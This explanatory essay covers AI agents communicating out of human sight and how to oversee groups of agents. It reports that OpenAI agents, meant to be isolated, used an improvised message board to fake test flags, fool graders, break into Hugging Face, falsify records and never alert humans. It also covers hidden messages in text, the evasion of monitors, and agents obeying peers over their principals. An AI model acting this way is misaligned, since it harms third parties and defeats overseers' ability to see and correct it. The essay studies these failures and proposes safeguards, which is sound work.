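The obvious reply to Davenport is that AI monitors can read everything. In *Mapping AI’s Rapid Advance*, a Noema interview during the Biden administration, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said the industry would end up with "AI checking AI" because the work was too hard for people alone. He was talking about finding out what a new model knows, when people can only ask the questions that occur to them. Message logs present the same problem, because people tend to search them for the kinds of misconduct they have already thought of.

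An AI monitor can read messages fast enough to keep up. If each message takes one second, ten copies of the monitor can read 70,000 messages in about two hours. They can also retain what an agent wrote three days earlier, which a tired human reader may forget.

The objection to using an AI monitor is that someone then has to oversee it. Otherwise people are only trusting one more AI system instead of many agents, and the agents might manipulate the monitor or collude with it. Adding another AI system to watch the monitor raises the same problem.

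People can break this chain, because they can test a monitor without reading all the traffic. If they plant 200 known harmful messages and the monitor flags 180, its catch rate is about 90%, give or take four percentage points. They can also read a random sample of the messages it let through. Neither check takes longer when the agents send more messages.

Planted messages test a monitor only on misconduct that people thought to plant, so Schmidt's difficulty applies here too. Adding a second monitor may help less than it appears. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful messages and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. But copies of one model may miss the same 10%.

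AI monitors can therefore take over most of the reading, and for large groups there is no realistic alternative. But a person still has to judge whether an alarm is justified. In the example above, only about one flagged message in 80 is harmful, and someone who can't understand the messages can't tell which one.

### What happened at Facebook

The best-known story about AI systems with a private language comes from Facebook. In June 2017, its AI research group described agents that negotiated over how to divide a set of items. The researchers had first trained the agents to write English. In some experiments, the agents then practised with each other and were rewarded only for the deal they got. Messages that led to good deals became more likely, whether or not they were grammatical. After thousands of conversations, one agent wrote "Balls have zero to me to me to me" and kept repeating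 the last two words.

Dhruv Batra, a visiting researcher in the group, compared this to shorthand, giving the example of an agent that repeats a word five times to ask for five copies of an item. Snopes, the fact-checking site that quotes him, calls the agents' code easy to decipher. That may overstate how easy it is, since Batra's example was only an illustration and his colleague Mike Lewis said the code was hard for people to understand.

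That summer, news outlets reported that frightened researchers had shut down the experiment after the machines invented a secret language. Lewis told Snopes that nobody had panicked and that the project was still running. The group stopped those experiments because it wanted agents that could negotiate with people, and in later ones it rewarded the agents for correct English.

The experiment still matters for control because it shows that agents can drift away from readable language without intending to hide anything. These agents drifted because the researchers forgot to reward them for using English. Any developer that rewards a group of agents only for results creates the same incentive. Facebook could fix the problem easily because it trained its own agents, but a shop that rents agents from a developer can't change what they were rewarded for.

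Researchers had also been producing such languages on purpose. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) surveys a field that puts untrained agents in situations where they must invent a language to communicate. Language models, unlike these agents, already know English when they start communicating.

### A phone call in beeps

Two programmers caused a similar stir in February 2025 when they demonstrated GibberLink. In their video, an AI agent phones a hotel, and the agent that answers says it is also an AI. Both then switch from English to rapid beeps. This Is Beirut's *With Gibberlink, AIs Talk to Each Other and Keep Us Out* describes a later video with three AI systems and calls their sounds "completely unintelligible to humans".

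Nobody can follow the beeps by ear, but they encode ordinary text, not a new language. A freely available program called ggwave cut the agents' text into small pieces and turned each piece into a tone, and the same program at the other end measured the tones and put the text back together. With 16 possible tones, each one carries four bits of data, so two tones are enough for a letter. Fax machines and dial-up modems work in much the same way. The agents switched to tones because the programmers had told them to do so when they recognised another AI system, not because they had decided to exclude anyone.

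With ggwave, neither agent has to produce or recognise speech. This reduces human control only slightly, because anyone with ggwave can decode the call, and the resulting text may be more accurate than a transcript of speech. However, a person who happens to be listening and would have objected to something would notice it too late.

### Cold hands and a ledger that remembers

A more serious case for concern comes from Emergence AI, a New York company that runs simulated towns for AI agents. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergence World* that the company built the towns because some changes in agents' behaviour may appear only after weeks or months. Companies may leave real agents running that long, but most tests set one clear task and give a score within hours. The first experiment ran five towns for 15 days.

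The company reported on a second experiment in September 2026. It set up eight towns of ten agents each, and most towns ran for 16 days. Within each of seven towns, all agents used models from the same developer, while the eighth town had a mixture. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), the agents had more than 120 tools and an economy with a central bank and a reputation system. The experiment used more than 850,000 model calls and close to 50 billion tokens.

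Within days, the agents were using expressions nobody had taught them. Claude agents wrote "name-first" when an agent took responsibility for a claim by signing it. OpenAI agents called a confirmed absence of evidence a "clean null". In the mixed town, agents used "cold read" 1,472 times to mean a check by someone with no stake in the result. Mistral agents warned each other about 5,000 times that the ledger remembers, meaning that past actions would count against them. Satya Nitta, the company's executive chair, said in Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) that nobody had instructed the agents to invent a language.

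Some sentences that AI agents write look like nonsense until the reader knows the vocabulary. A Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" meant independent reviewers, so the paper had probably improved with each of three reviews. A DeepSeek agent's claim that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted" is harder to understand. Demurrage here means a tax on idle wealth, but knowing that doesn't make the rest clear.

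#### How much was unreadable?

Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reported that up to half of the agents' messages became unintelligible to humans. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, a Russian article based on the company's full report, gives lower figures and a different account of how the company got them. It says other language models were asked to judge whether an observer with technical training could recover the general meaning of the messages. They rated 40% of messages as unclear in the Gemini town, 35% in the OpenAI town and 30% in the Claude town.

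SmarterArticles gives about 55%, 50% and over 40% for the same three, and about 20% for DeepSeek, and says Qwen and Mistral agents stayed broadly readable. It says the groups reached these levels in the first days, so they may be peaks while The Insider's figures cover the whole run. SmarterArticles also says human reviewers did the rating, but The Insider's version seems more reliable because it describes the instructions.

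If that version is right, the experiment didn't measure how much people could understand. A person with a list of the agents' expressions might do much better than the ratings suggest. The 40% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how the same raters would score the messages of human engineers or nurses who have worked together for two weeks.

Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, adds that the company ran each town only once, so nobody knows how regularly such slang appears. He also says no one has shown that the agents hide anything on purpose, and The Insider says the company's report makes a similar point. The company has not yet released the full transcripts, according to SmarterArticles, so outsiders can't check the language findings.

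#### Why slang appears

Other experiments make it plausible that the slang was no accident. Baronchelli has studied a "naming game" for twenty years. Agents meet in pairs, each proposes a name for the same thing, and they adjust their choices depending on whether the names match. No agent can see what the whole group is doing, yet one name can spread until everyone uses it. In 2015, he and Damon Centola found the same among people paid for matching. Quadir reports in *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* that groups of language models do it too.

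Agents' memory also seems to matter. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two language-model agents, a sender and a receiver, settle on a code using only the history of their exchanges. According to the paper's subtitle, the design of the agents' memory drives the emergence of a language.

Pressure to save time probably also helps agents develop their own languages. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes GlossoGen, a platform for controlled experiments on this. In one scenario, one agent can see a sick alien's symptoms, another knows the treatment, and the alien gets worse while they talk. This gives the agents good reason to shorten their messages over repeated rounds. In another game, in which agents look for differences, they did develop their own language.

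This can happen without any wish for secrecy, and people form slang for the same reasons. A new employee can learn the slang by talking with colleagues, but a supervisor who reads a log after two weeks has missed the conversations in which the words got their meaning. Schmidt Sciences also points out that a person can no longer take over from an agent in the middle of a task if they can't understand the earlier messages.

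People also cause some of the strange language. According to UTS (2026), people had told agents on Moltbook to act in specific ways, such as making up the kind of code language a child might invent.

### Numbers instead of words

Agents that use slang still communicate in words, but models can also exchange the numbers they use internally, which leaves no text for people to read.

A language model turns each token it reads into long lists of numbers, and stores many of them so that it doesn't have to process the text again. To write, it uses its latest list to calculate how likely each possible next token is, picks one, and repeats. A message to another model therefore contains only the tokens the first model picked, and the receiver has to build its own lists from them.

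In direct exchange, a model that has read a document, for instance, sends another model the numbers it stored while reading instead of text. If the two models differ, a small additional network translates the numbers, because the same number means different things in different models. The receiver adds them to its own store and continues almost as if it had read the document itself.

Models can pass much more information to each other as lists of numbers than as text. One token chosen from 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits. A list of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many, although much of that may be useless to the receiver. The measured benefits are far smaller. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu et al., 2025) found that models exchanging stored numbers answered about 3% to 5% more accurately than models exchanging text, and about twice as fast.

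This is much harder for a person to supervise than slang, because a log of the exchange would contain only numbers. Schmidt Sciences mentions methods that translate a model's internal states into ordinary language. These may help, but the translations are hard to check when nobody can read the original.

However, it is easier to prevent agents from sharing their internal states than from developing slang, which appears without anyone planning it. Agents normally can't share these states unless a developer has built a connection for it. A developer can leave the connection out, but the agents will then be somewhat slower and less accurate.

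### Schmidt's limit

In the Noema interview, Schmidt described a future in which many people's agents work together on new problems and perhaps develop their own language. He expected this within five years rather than ten. In his view, the limit comes when agents "communicate and do things in ways that we as humans do not understand", and he wondered whether the answer was to unplug the computer.

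Schmidt sounded more certain in a talk at Harvard, part of which Nikola transcribed on the Effective Altruism Forum. He retold a scenario, which he attributed to Sam Altman of OpenAI, in which computers talk to each other in a language people can't understand and their collective intelligence rises very rapidly. His answer was "We're going to unplug them all." Because the scenario combines the language with a rapid gain in power, it isn't clear that he would unplug two harmless agents just for using odd expressions.

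His limit is also hard to apply. He said there won't be one day when everybody realises what has happened, because capabilities grow month by month. People's understanding of AI messages can fade just as gradually. If raters find 35% of messages unclear, someone has to decide whether that is past the limit, and the percentage depends on who does the rating.

This view is also in some tension with his expectation that AI will check AI. Suppose a monitor understands an exchange perfectly and explains it to a person who can't follow the original. If the explanation is enough, the agents may use any language the monitor can read. If it isn't, AI monitoring can't replace human understanding, and people will have to restrict agents to language that people can read. Relying on the explanation seems right for low-stakes work where people can check the results. Requiring human-readable language is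 safer where a mistaken explanation could do serious damage.

According to ForkLog, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman predicted in 2023 that people would give future AI products a high-level goal and that the products would use every available tool to pursue it, including conversations with people and other AIs. His prediction leaves open whether people should be able to read those conversations.

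### Would a readability rule work?

A rule based on Schmidt's limit might let AI agents communicate only in language that people can understand. Such a rule would forbid too little in some cases and too much in others.

A ban on unreadable messages would forbid too little because readable messages can also mislead. An agent that has deleted the failing tests can truthfully write "all remaining tests pass". A plain English paragraph can carry a hidden message in the first letters of its sentences. When Claude 3 Opus helped a weaker model write insecure code, a reader could have understood every request Opus received without seeing what the requested parts were for.

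A strict rule that AI systems may only send each other messages people can read directly would forbid too much, because most people can't read most of what computers send each other. A hospital scanner transmits an image as compressed data, and a bank encrypts its customers' details so that strangers can't read them. Under the rule, an agent would have to send a customer's card number unencrypted. GibberLink would also break the rule, although a free program can decode it.

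A better rule would require the agents' operator to be able to turn any message into something a trained person can understand. Compressed images would pass, and so would encrypted messages if the operator holds the key. Exchanges of internal states would fail for now. Slang is the difficult case, because a list of definitions may be out of date by the next day.

Operators could measure how well people follow agents' messages by asking them to predict what the receiving agent will do next. If readers see 100 messages and choose from four possible actions for each, they would get about 25 right by guessing. If they get 80 right in the first week and 50 in the third, they are losing track of the agents and someone should step in. This test is harder than the one in Emergence's towns, where raters only had to judge whether they could recover the general meaning, but it is closer to what a supervisor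 needs to know. It won't expose every lie, so people also have to compare what agents write with what they do.

Developers who want readable messages should use the prediction test only to check whether people still understand them, not to train the agents. Training agents to write correct English, as Facebook did with its negotiators, may be safe, but training is riskier when the reward depends on how innocent the text looks. *GlossoGen* (2026) cites a study by Baker and co-workers of models that write out their reasoning. When the researchers penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it could learn to keep cheating without writing the intention down.

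## When agents communicated although they were meant to be isolated

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but they organised the attack on a message board they had made themselves. The agents achieved a good deal together, but almost none of it was what anyone had asked for, so the incident tests both the case for letting AI systems communicate and the case for human control.

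Two accounts appeared on 26 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) is the company's own, published with a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside view. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety.

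### The first note

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent's actions can affect. Some exercises let agents delegate work to each other with an official tool, but in most, each agent is supposed to work alone. Many exercises also don't allow internet access. The agents shared one service, however, Artifactory, from which they could install software packages.

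On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file that was missing from its task. It guessed that another agent might have it and saved a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Its written reasoning suggests that it didn't expect much to come of this. From the next day, other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

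The board soon helped agents break other rules. By 26 May, some had reached the internet, partly by using information from it. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and agents going online without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents using the board. The staff decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

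On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt it over the next two days, which erased the board. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack*, reported that OpenAI had discovered the messages and taken away the agents' ability to post them. OpenAI later said that the erasure was a side effect of the repairs and that the leaders in charge of the response did not know the board existed. If that is right, the company had not yet deliberately tried to stop the agents from communicating.

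### Six days in July

OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July. One of them, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a secret text called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way.

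By 8 July, the agents had found a new way to leave each other messages. Wijk and colleagues traced the main message board to an agent that had concluded its task was impossible and asked whether anyone had an idea. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off.

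The agents quickly worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they believed that OpenAI's grader would also read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. Some hoped to find clues in test material stored on Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day, agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period quickly joined in.

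By OpenAI's count, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data. They also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. Separately, they broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials.

None of this improved the agents' scores. They had misjudged the grader, which checked only whether the flag was correct, so they could have passed with the flags they already had.

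Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July and announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, an alarm about its own systems led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some login details that the agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

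### Three visits to OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their agreement with the company covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, or how well the company responded.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited Wijk and colleagues to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

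Their findings changed with each visit. They started with about 80 transcripts, the records of what individual agents did and wrote, and ended with about 1,300. They didn't learn until the last visit that some agents had falsified parts of those records.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that took a while to catch and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that the AI readers had misled them on purpose. The number of messages comes from a copy of the board itself, so it is more reliable than the number of attackers or the account of their motives, which depend on the AI readers' reports.

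### What the messages added

Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long time to work. This is a judgement, since nobody ran the same agents without a board, but the messages show several ways communication helped.

Agents divided the work, with some looking for software weaknesses, some looking for login details and some mostly coordinating the others. The agent that had started the main board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer became an orchestrator, though no person had appointed it. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be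 traced to this orchestrator.

The notes on the board also kept an agent's discoveries available to the others after its budget ran out and it stopped. The ten agents that shared their solved steps in the earlier calculation had the same advantage.

The group was not especially well organised. Agents interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Activity on the board then fell, but OpenAI's timeline shows agents taking more data from Hugging Face later that day and on 13 July.

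#### Sacrifices

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to learn something for the others. One volunteered for an experiment that might crash its run and promised to report back, but sent no more messages. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it. The orchestrator assigned long-running agents to recruit volunteers among agents with little budget left.

Agents that recruited others for experiments could be insistent. One agent had agreed to an experiment that would almost certainly ruin its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another told it that the result would help hundreds of agents and asked it to "please honor commit". The reluctant agent apparently went ahead. Other agents tried one kind of risky experiment, but the agent that first proposed it removed it from its own run minutes before submitting its work, because it thought the risk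 outweighed the benefit.

The agents' beliefs make these sacrifices look less generous. Many volunteers had already seen their flag by cheating and expected the grader to fail them for it, so they thought they had little to lose. The AI readers sorted the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 21 wanted to help other agents or the group. An agent could have both motives, and for most of them, helping the group probably also looked like a way to pass their own test.

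#### Permission from a stranger

Agents also adopted goals from one another. One considered running code on Hugging Face's systems but noted that its task did not cover this. It wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. According to OpenAI, the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the other agent had no right to authorise anything.

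This resembles the case of Ash, an agent that researchers tried to break, which followed a "constitution" that a stranger could edit. On the message board, however, the instruction came from another agent, and no person was trying to cause trouble. Agents also took the others' behaviour as a reason to continue. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

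This is the most worrying part of the incident for human control. The agent that paused had reached the right conclusion on its own, then abandoned it because of a message from another agent.

### The agents that refused

Not every agent that found the board joined in. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another wrote that the agents were plainly hacking infrastructure and should not be doing so. Some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

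Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to take part, and another that refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using login details it had no right to. The researchers found that ethical concerns rarely made much difference to what agents did.

In one case, an objection did stop a plan. An agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the others to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get around security, and the first agent obeyed. Yet the agent that vetoed the email seems to be the same one that had found the Hugging Face login details and first got data out of the company's servers.

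The veto supports the claim that agents can correct each other if they are allowed to communicate. But no agent told a human what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, but none of these agents tried. Some thought that reporting was not their task. Others saw no easy way to reach a person and did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the board instead, where only other agents would read them.

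About 1,200 agents knew about the board, and Hugging Face still had to discover the attack for itself.

### Where the habit came from

OpenAI thinks the agents learned to communicate in this way as a side effect of being trained to work together using an official tool. Cooperation is useful in that setting, and OpenAI believes the models generalised from it and sometimes looked for ways to cooperate when they didn't have the tool.

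In training, the communication often began when an agent left itself a reminder. Another agent found the note, inferred that it was not alone and realised that it could write back in the same place. The coding agent's reminder to clear the cache, which a different agent read overnight, would be a harmless version of this. Training then reinforced the habit. During one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

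The message board may have been part of the training. According to Willison, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model on 11 June, and that model could benefit from messages left by earlier models. It could have learned to use message boards by finding one, regardless of what it had learned from the official tool. Both explanations may be true. OpenAI could distinguish between them by training similar models with and without the official tool, but it does not report having done so, and the outside investigators weren't asked to look into it.

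If OpenAI's explanation is right, teaching agents to cooperate over authorised channels may also teach them to look for unauthorised ones. Developers who want agents to use only authorised channels would then have to train them to tell the difference, which OpenAI says it is now trying to do.

### What each side can claim

OpenAI says agent communication "is not problematic behavior on its own". The company sells agents that work in teams, so it has an interest in saying this, but some of the evidence supports it. Agents also broke rules without help from other agents. On 8 May, before there was a board, an agent with an impossible task tried to break into Artifactory and failed. Five days later, an agent that could not find a file used someone else's exposed Hugging Face login to search for it.

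The tasks seem to have caused much of the trouble. The 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. Agents were more than 40 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as one that had been solved before. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the board. Someone who favours communication can therefore argue that OpenAI should have fixed the test, or trained its agents to stop when they were stuck.

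They can also point out that these agents lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. In a test OpenAI created afterwards, models were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they had those products' software and instructions. OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, but if the result holds up, it suggests that agents can be made much safer without cutting them off from one another.

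The case for control is that communication turned a small problem into a large one. The agent that tried to break into Artifactory on its own failed. When one agent on the board found login details, every other agent there could use them, and when one got into a server, hundreds abandoned other projects to follow. The messages also made it easier for agents to set aside their doubts. The people with the authority to limit or stop the exchange could not do so while they did not know about it.

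The evidence is compatible with both arguments. Agents began to look for a way out because their tasks were impossible, and communication explains why so many of them ended up at Hugging Face. The board made the agents more capable, as supporters of communication would expect. But the agents used the extra capability to cheat on a test they could already have passed, and they harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test.

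The incident gives less support to a rule that humans must start every exchange. OpenAI already had a stricter policy, since these agents were not supposed to communicate with each other at all.

### A ban that nobody enforced

OpenAI's policy amounted to a prohibition, the strictest of the five positions, but the agents communicated anyway. The company had withheld the official communication tool but left the agents a shared place to write, which they used as a message board. Staff saw the board in late May and again on 27 June, and it stayed in use. After repairs erased it, OpenAI restarted the tests, and the agents had a new board within about a day.

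An unenforced ban may be worse than no ban, because people who believe their agents are isolated have little reason to check for messages. OpenAI used AI monitors to read agents' written reasoning in many of its training runs and for most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI does not say it left the monitors off because it thought the agents were isolated, but such a belief would make that decision easier.

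Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini he was "not so surprised" that the agents had worked together, since collaboration among agents is a trend in the industry. He was more critical of the lack of oversight, calling reading agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" and saying he didn't know why leading AI companies weren't doing it.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, early enough to prevent the attack. But OpenAI improved the monitor after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim.

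One reason to find it plausible is that the agents put a lot of effort into making the records of their actions misleading, but the investigators found no evidence that they tried to disguise their reasoning. The two accounts differ on how far the agents succeeded in altering the records. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, all of them apparently small tests, whereas OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Even if OpenAI is right, a developer can't assume that its records are complete and accurate.

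An alert also achieves little unless someone acts on it. The people who investigated the alarm on 27 June found the message board but let the test continue, and the attack came two weeks later.

Supporters of prohibition can fairly reply that OpenAI never really tried it. A developer controls the machines its agents run on, which makes prohibition more practical inside one company than on the open internet. If each agent had had its own package store, neither board could have existed in that form. But the agents also passed information through several other places, some of them outside OpenAI. The investigators think these carried only a small part of the traffic, perhaps because the main board was available. If OpenAI had closed the board, it would have needed to watch the agents to find out whether they had moved somewhere else.

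## Safety measures for groups of agents

OpenAI meant its agents to work alone but left them a shared place to write. Since July 2026, it has separated them more thoroughly and added monitoring, new training, and rules for when staff must stop a run. A company that uses agents but doesn't develop them can take many of these measures too. Each measure makes the agents less useful in some way, and none guards against every failure.

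Suppose a café chain has three agents. One tracks stock, one negotiates purchases and one pays invoices. The purchasing agent may order up to $5,000 of coffee at a time and negotiates with a coffee roaster's sales agent. Both companies want a deal but disagree about the price, and the chain doesn't want the roaster to learn the most it would pay.

Half of this arrangement already exists. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, report that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, though humans still negotiate for the suppliers. The researchers work at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and wrote the report for the Australian government. They list many measures for groups of agents but leave the choice to each organisation, because the right measures depend on how much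 harm a failure could do.

### Isolation and approved channels

Isolation by default means that an agent starts with no connection to the internet or to other agents, and people add only the connections its task requires. This limits how far a mistake or a malicious instruction can spread. The purchasing agent needs connections to the stock agent, the payments agent and the roaster's agent, but not to an agent that handles staff records. If the roaster's agent suggested continuing the negotiation on another website, the purchasing agent would be unable to connect to it.

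After the incident, OpenAI at first cut off all outgoing network traffic from the environment where the agents had run. It also removed the software store they had used as a message board. High-risk code from its models must now run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that if one layer fails, the other should still contain the code. This code can reach the web only through a service that stores copies of pages.

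An isolated purchasing agent can't look for a cheaper roaster or find out that its current one is about to go bankrupt. OpenAI says that its response as a whole came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", and on 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. An agent whose job is to deal with others also can't be completely isolated. The chain has to let the roaster's messages in, and any of them may contain a false claim.

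A company can restrict the remaining communication to an authorised channel for agents on the same task. In OpenAI's official collaboration tool, for example, a model can start a small number of subagents, which then exchange messages about their shared task. On the July message board, by contrast, agents with separate tasks pooled what they knew. The café chain could give each purchase its own channel. The agent that buys milk would then not learn that the roaster gave a discount for early payment, though the dairy might have given one too. A person can pass on such lessons, as OpenAI's staff did with ideas from its groups of mathematics agents. However, separate channels don't stop agents on the same task from misleading each other.

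Reid and colleagues also recommend that agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text. If the stock agent writes "we need more coffee soon", the purchasing agent has to guess the amount and the date. An empty date field on a form would make it stop and ask. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and co-workers in which roughly a third of the failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents. Engineers at the software development platform GitHub gave a similar diagnosis: "missing structure, not model capability". Anthropic reduces miscoordination in its research system by letting subagents report only to a lead agent. However, fixed forms have no field for an unusual offer, such as half the coffee now and half when the next ship arrives.

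Where agents do need free text, a program can reword each message before delivery to remove any hidden signal. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Roger and Greenblatt and conclude that rewording blocks many such signals but not all. In a purchase, rewording could also change the terms.

### Permissions and human approval

An agent that lacks permission to do something can sometimes get it done by asking an agent that has permission. Suppose the roaster's agent writes that the chain's manager has agreed to a $20,000 deposit. The purchasing agent can't make payments, but it passes the request to the payments agent, which can. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy", because the payments agent uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Language models are prone to this error because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever gives an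 instruction.

Reid and colleagues recommend two rules against it. An agent that delegates work should pass on only the permissions the work requires, and never more than it has. An agent about to take a sensitive action should check at that moment whether its principal has authorised it. The payments agent would then look for the manager's approval in the chain's own records, find none and refuse. In July, the agent that accepted another agent's "GO" did not make this check.

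These rules slow the work down, and a subagent may get stuck because nobody foresaw that it would need a certain file. They also don't prevent an agent from misusing its legitimate permissions. The purchasing agent could place ten orders of $4,900 in a day, so the chain should limit the daily total as well as the size of each order.

If the purchasing agent has sent subagents to compare prices, they may keep running after the chain switches the purchasing agent off. Reid and colleagues suggest passing the stop signal down to every subagent and giving each one a time limit in case the signal doesn't arrive.

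The chain can require a person's approval for actions that are expensive or hard to undo. Reid and colleagues would let automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and send the rest to people. A repeat order of the usual beans would go through automatically, while a two-year contract would wait for a manager. The manager can catch mistakes that the rules don't cover, but only with enough time to think. If the chain makes 200 purchases a day and each takes three minutes to check, a full review takes ten hours. Reviewing only one in twenty takes half an hour, but the chain must then correctly identify the 190 harmless purchases. It may also lose an offer that expires before the manager reads it.

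To keep reviewers from approving requests unread, Reid and colleagues propose limiting each reviewer's load and having the agents slow down when requests exceed that limit. The chain could also add orders it knows are bad to the queue and count how many its reviewers catch. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, think that human checks are probably necessary but may become infeasible at high volumes, and that a highly capable system might try to overwhelm or manipulate the people checking it.

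An AI reviewer can take over part of this work. In the "auto-review" mode of OpenAI's programming agent Codex, a second model examines actions that need special permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. In preliminary experiments on records of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. That is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no figure for false alarms, and a replay can't show what the agents would have done after the reviewer blocked them.

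### Records

A complete record contains every message, its sender and receiver, and what the receiver did next. Reid and colleagues would also record how the receiver interpreted the message, since mistakes often begin there. Each agent needs its own login, because a record can't distinguish agents that share one. OpenAI's agents shared a login, which the company has removed from new research work.

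Even a complete record of how an error happened may not show which agent to correct. Suppose the cafés need 820 kilograms of coffee. The stock agent rounds this up to 900, and the purchasing agent adds a fifth for safety, making it 1,080. The roaster's agent then offers a discount on orders of 1,500, and the purchasing agent accepts. Each step is defensible, but the cafés end up with almost twice the coffee they need. A final check of the order against the original request would have caught the excess. Reid and colleagues recommend such a check because agents tend to verify only their own part of a task.

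Shared files also need a record of their origin. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked a Claude agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a fitting name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A label naming the file's creator and its evidence would have made the empty file easier to recognise, but Reid and colleagues don't think any single measure would have fully solved the problem.

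Keeping records does little to limit what agents can do, but the records can expose private data, such as names and prices, and someone has to protect that data. Records also help mostly after the event, unless a monitor reads them as the agents work.

### Two limits of thirty minutes

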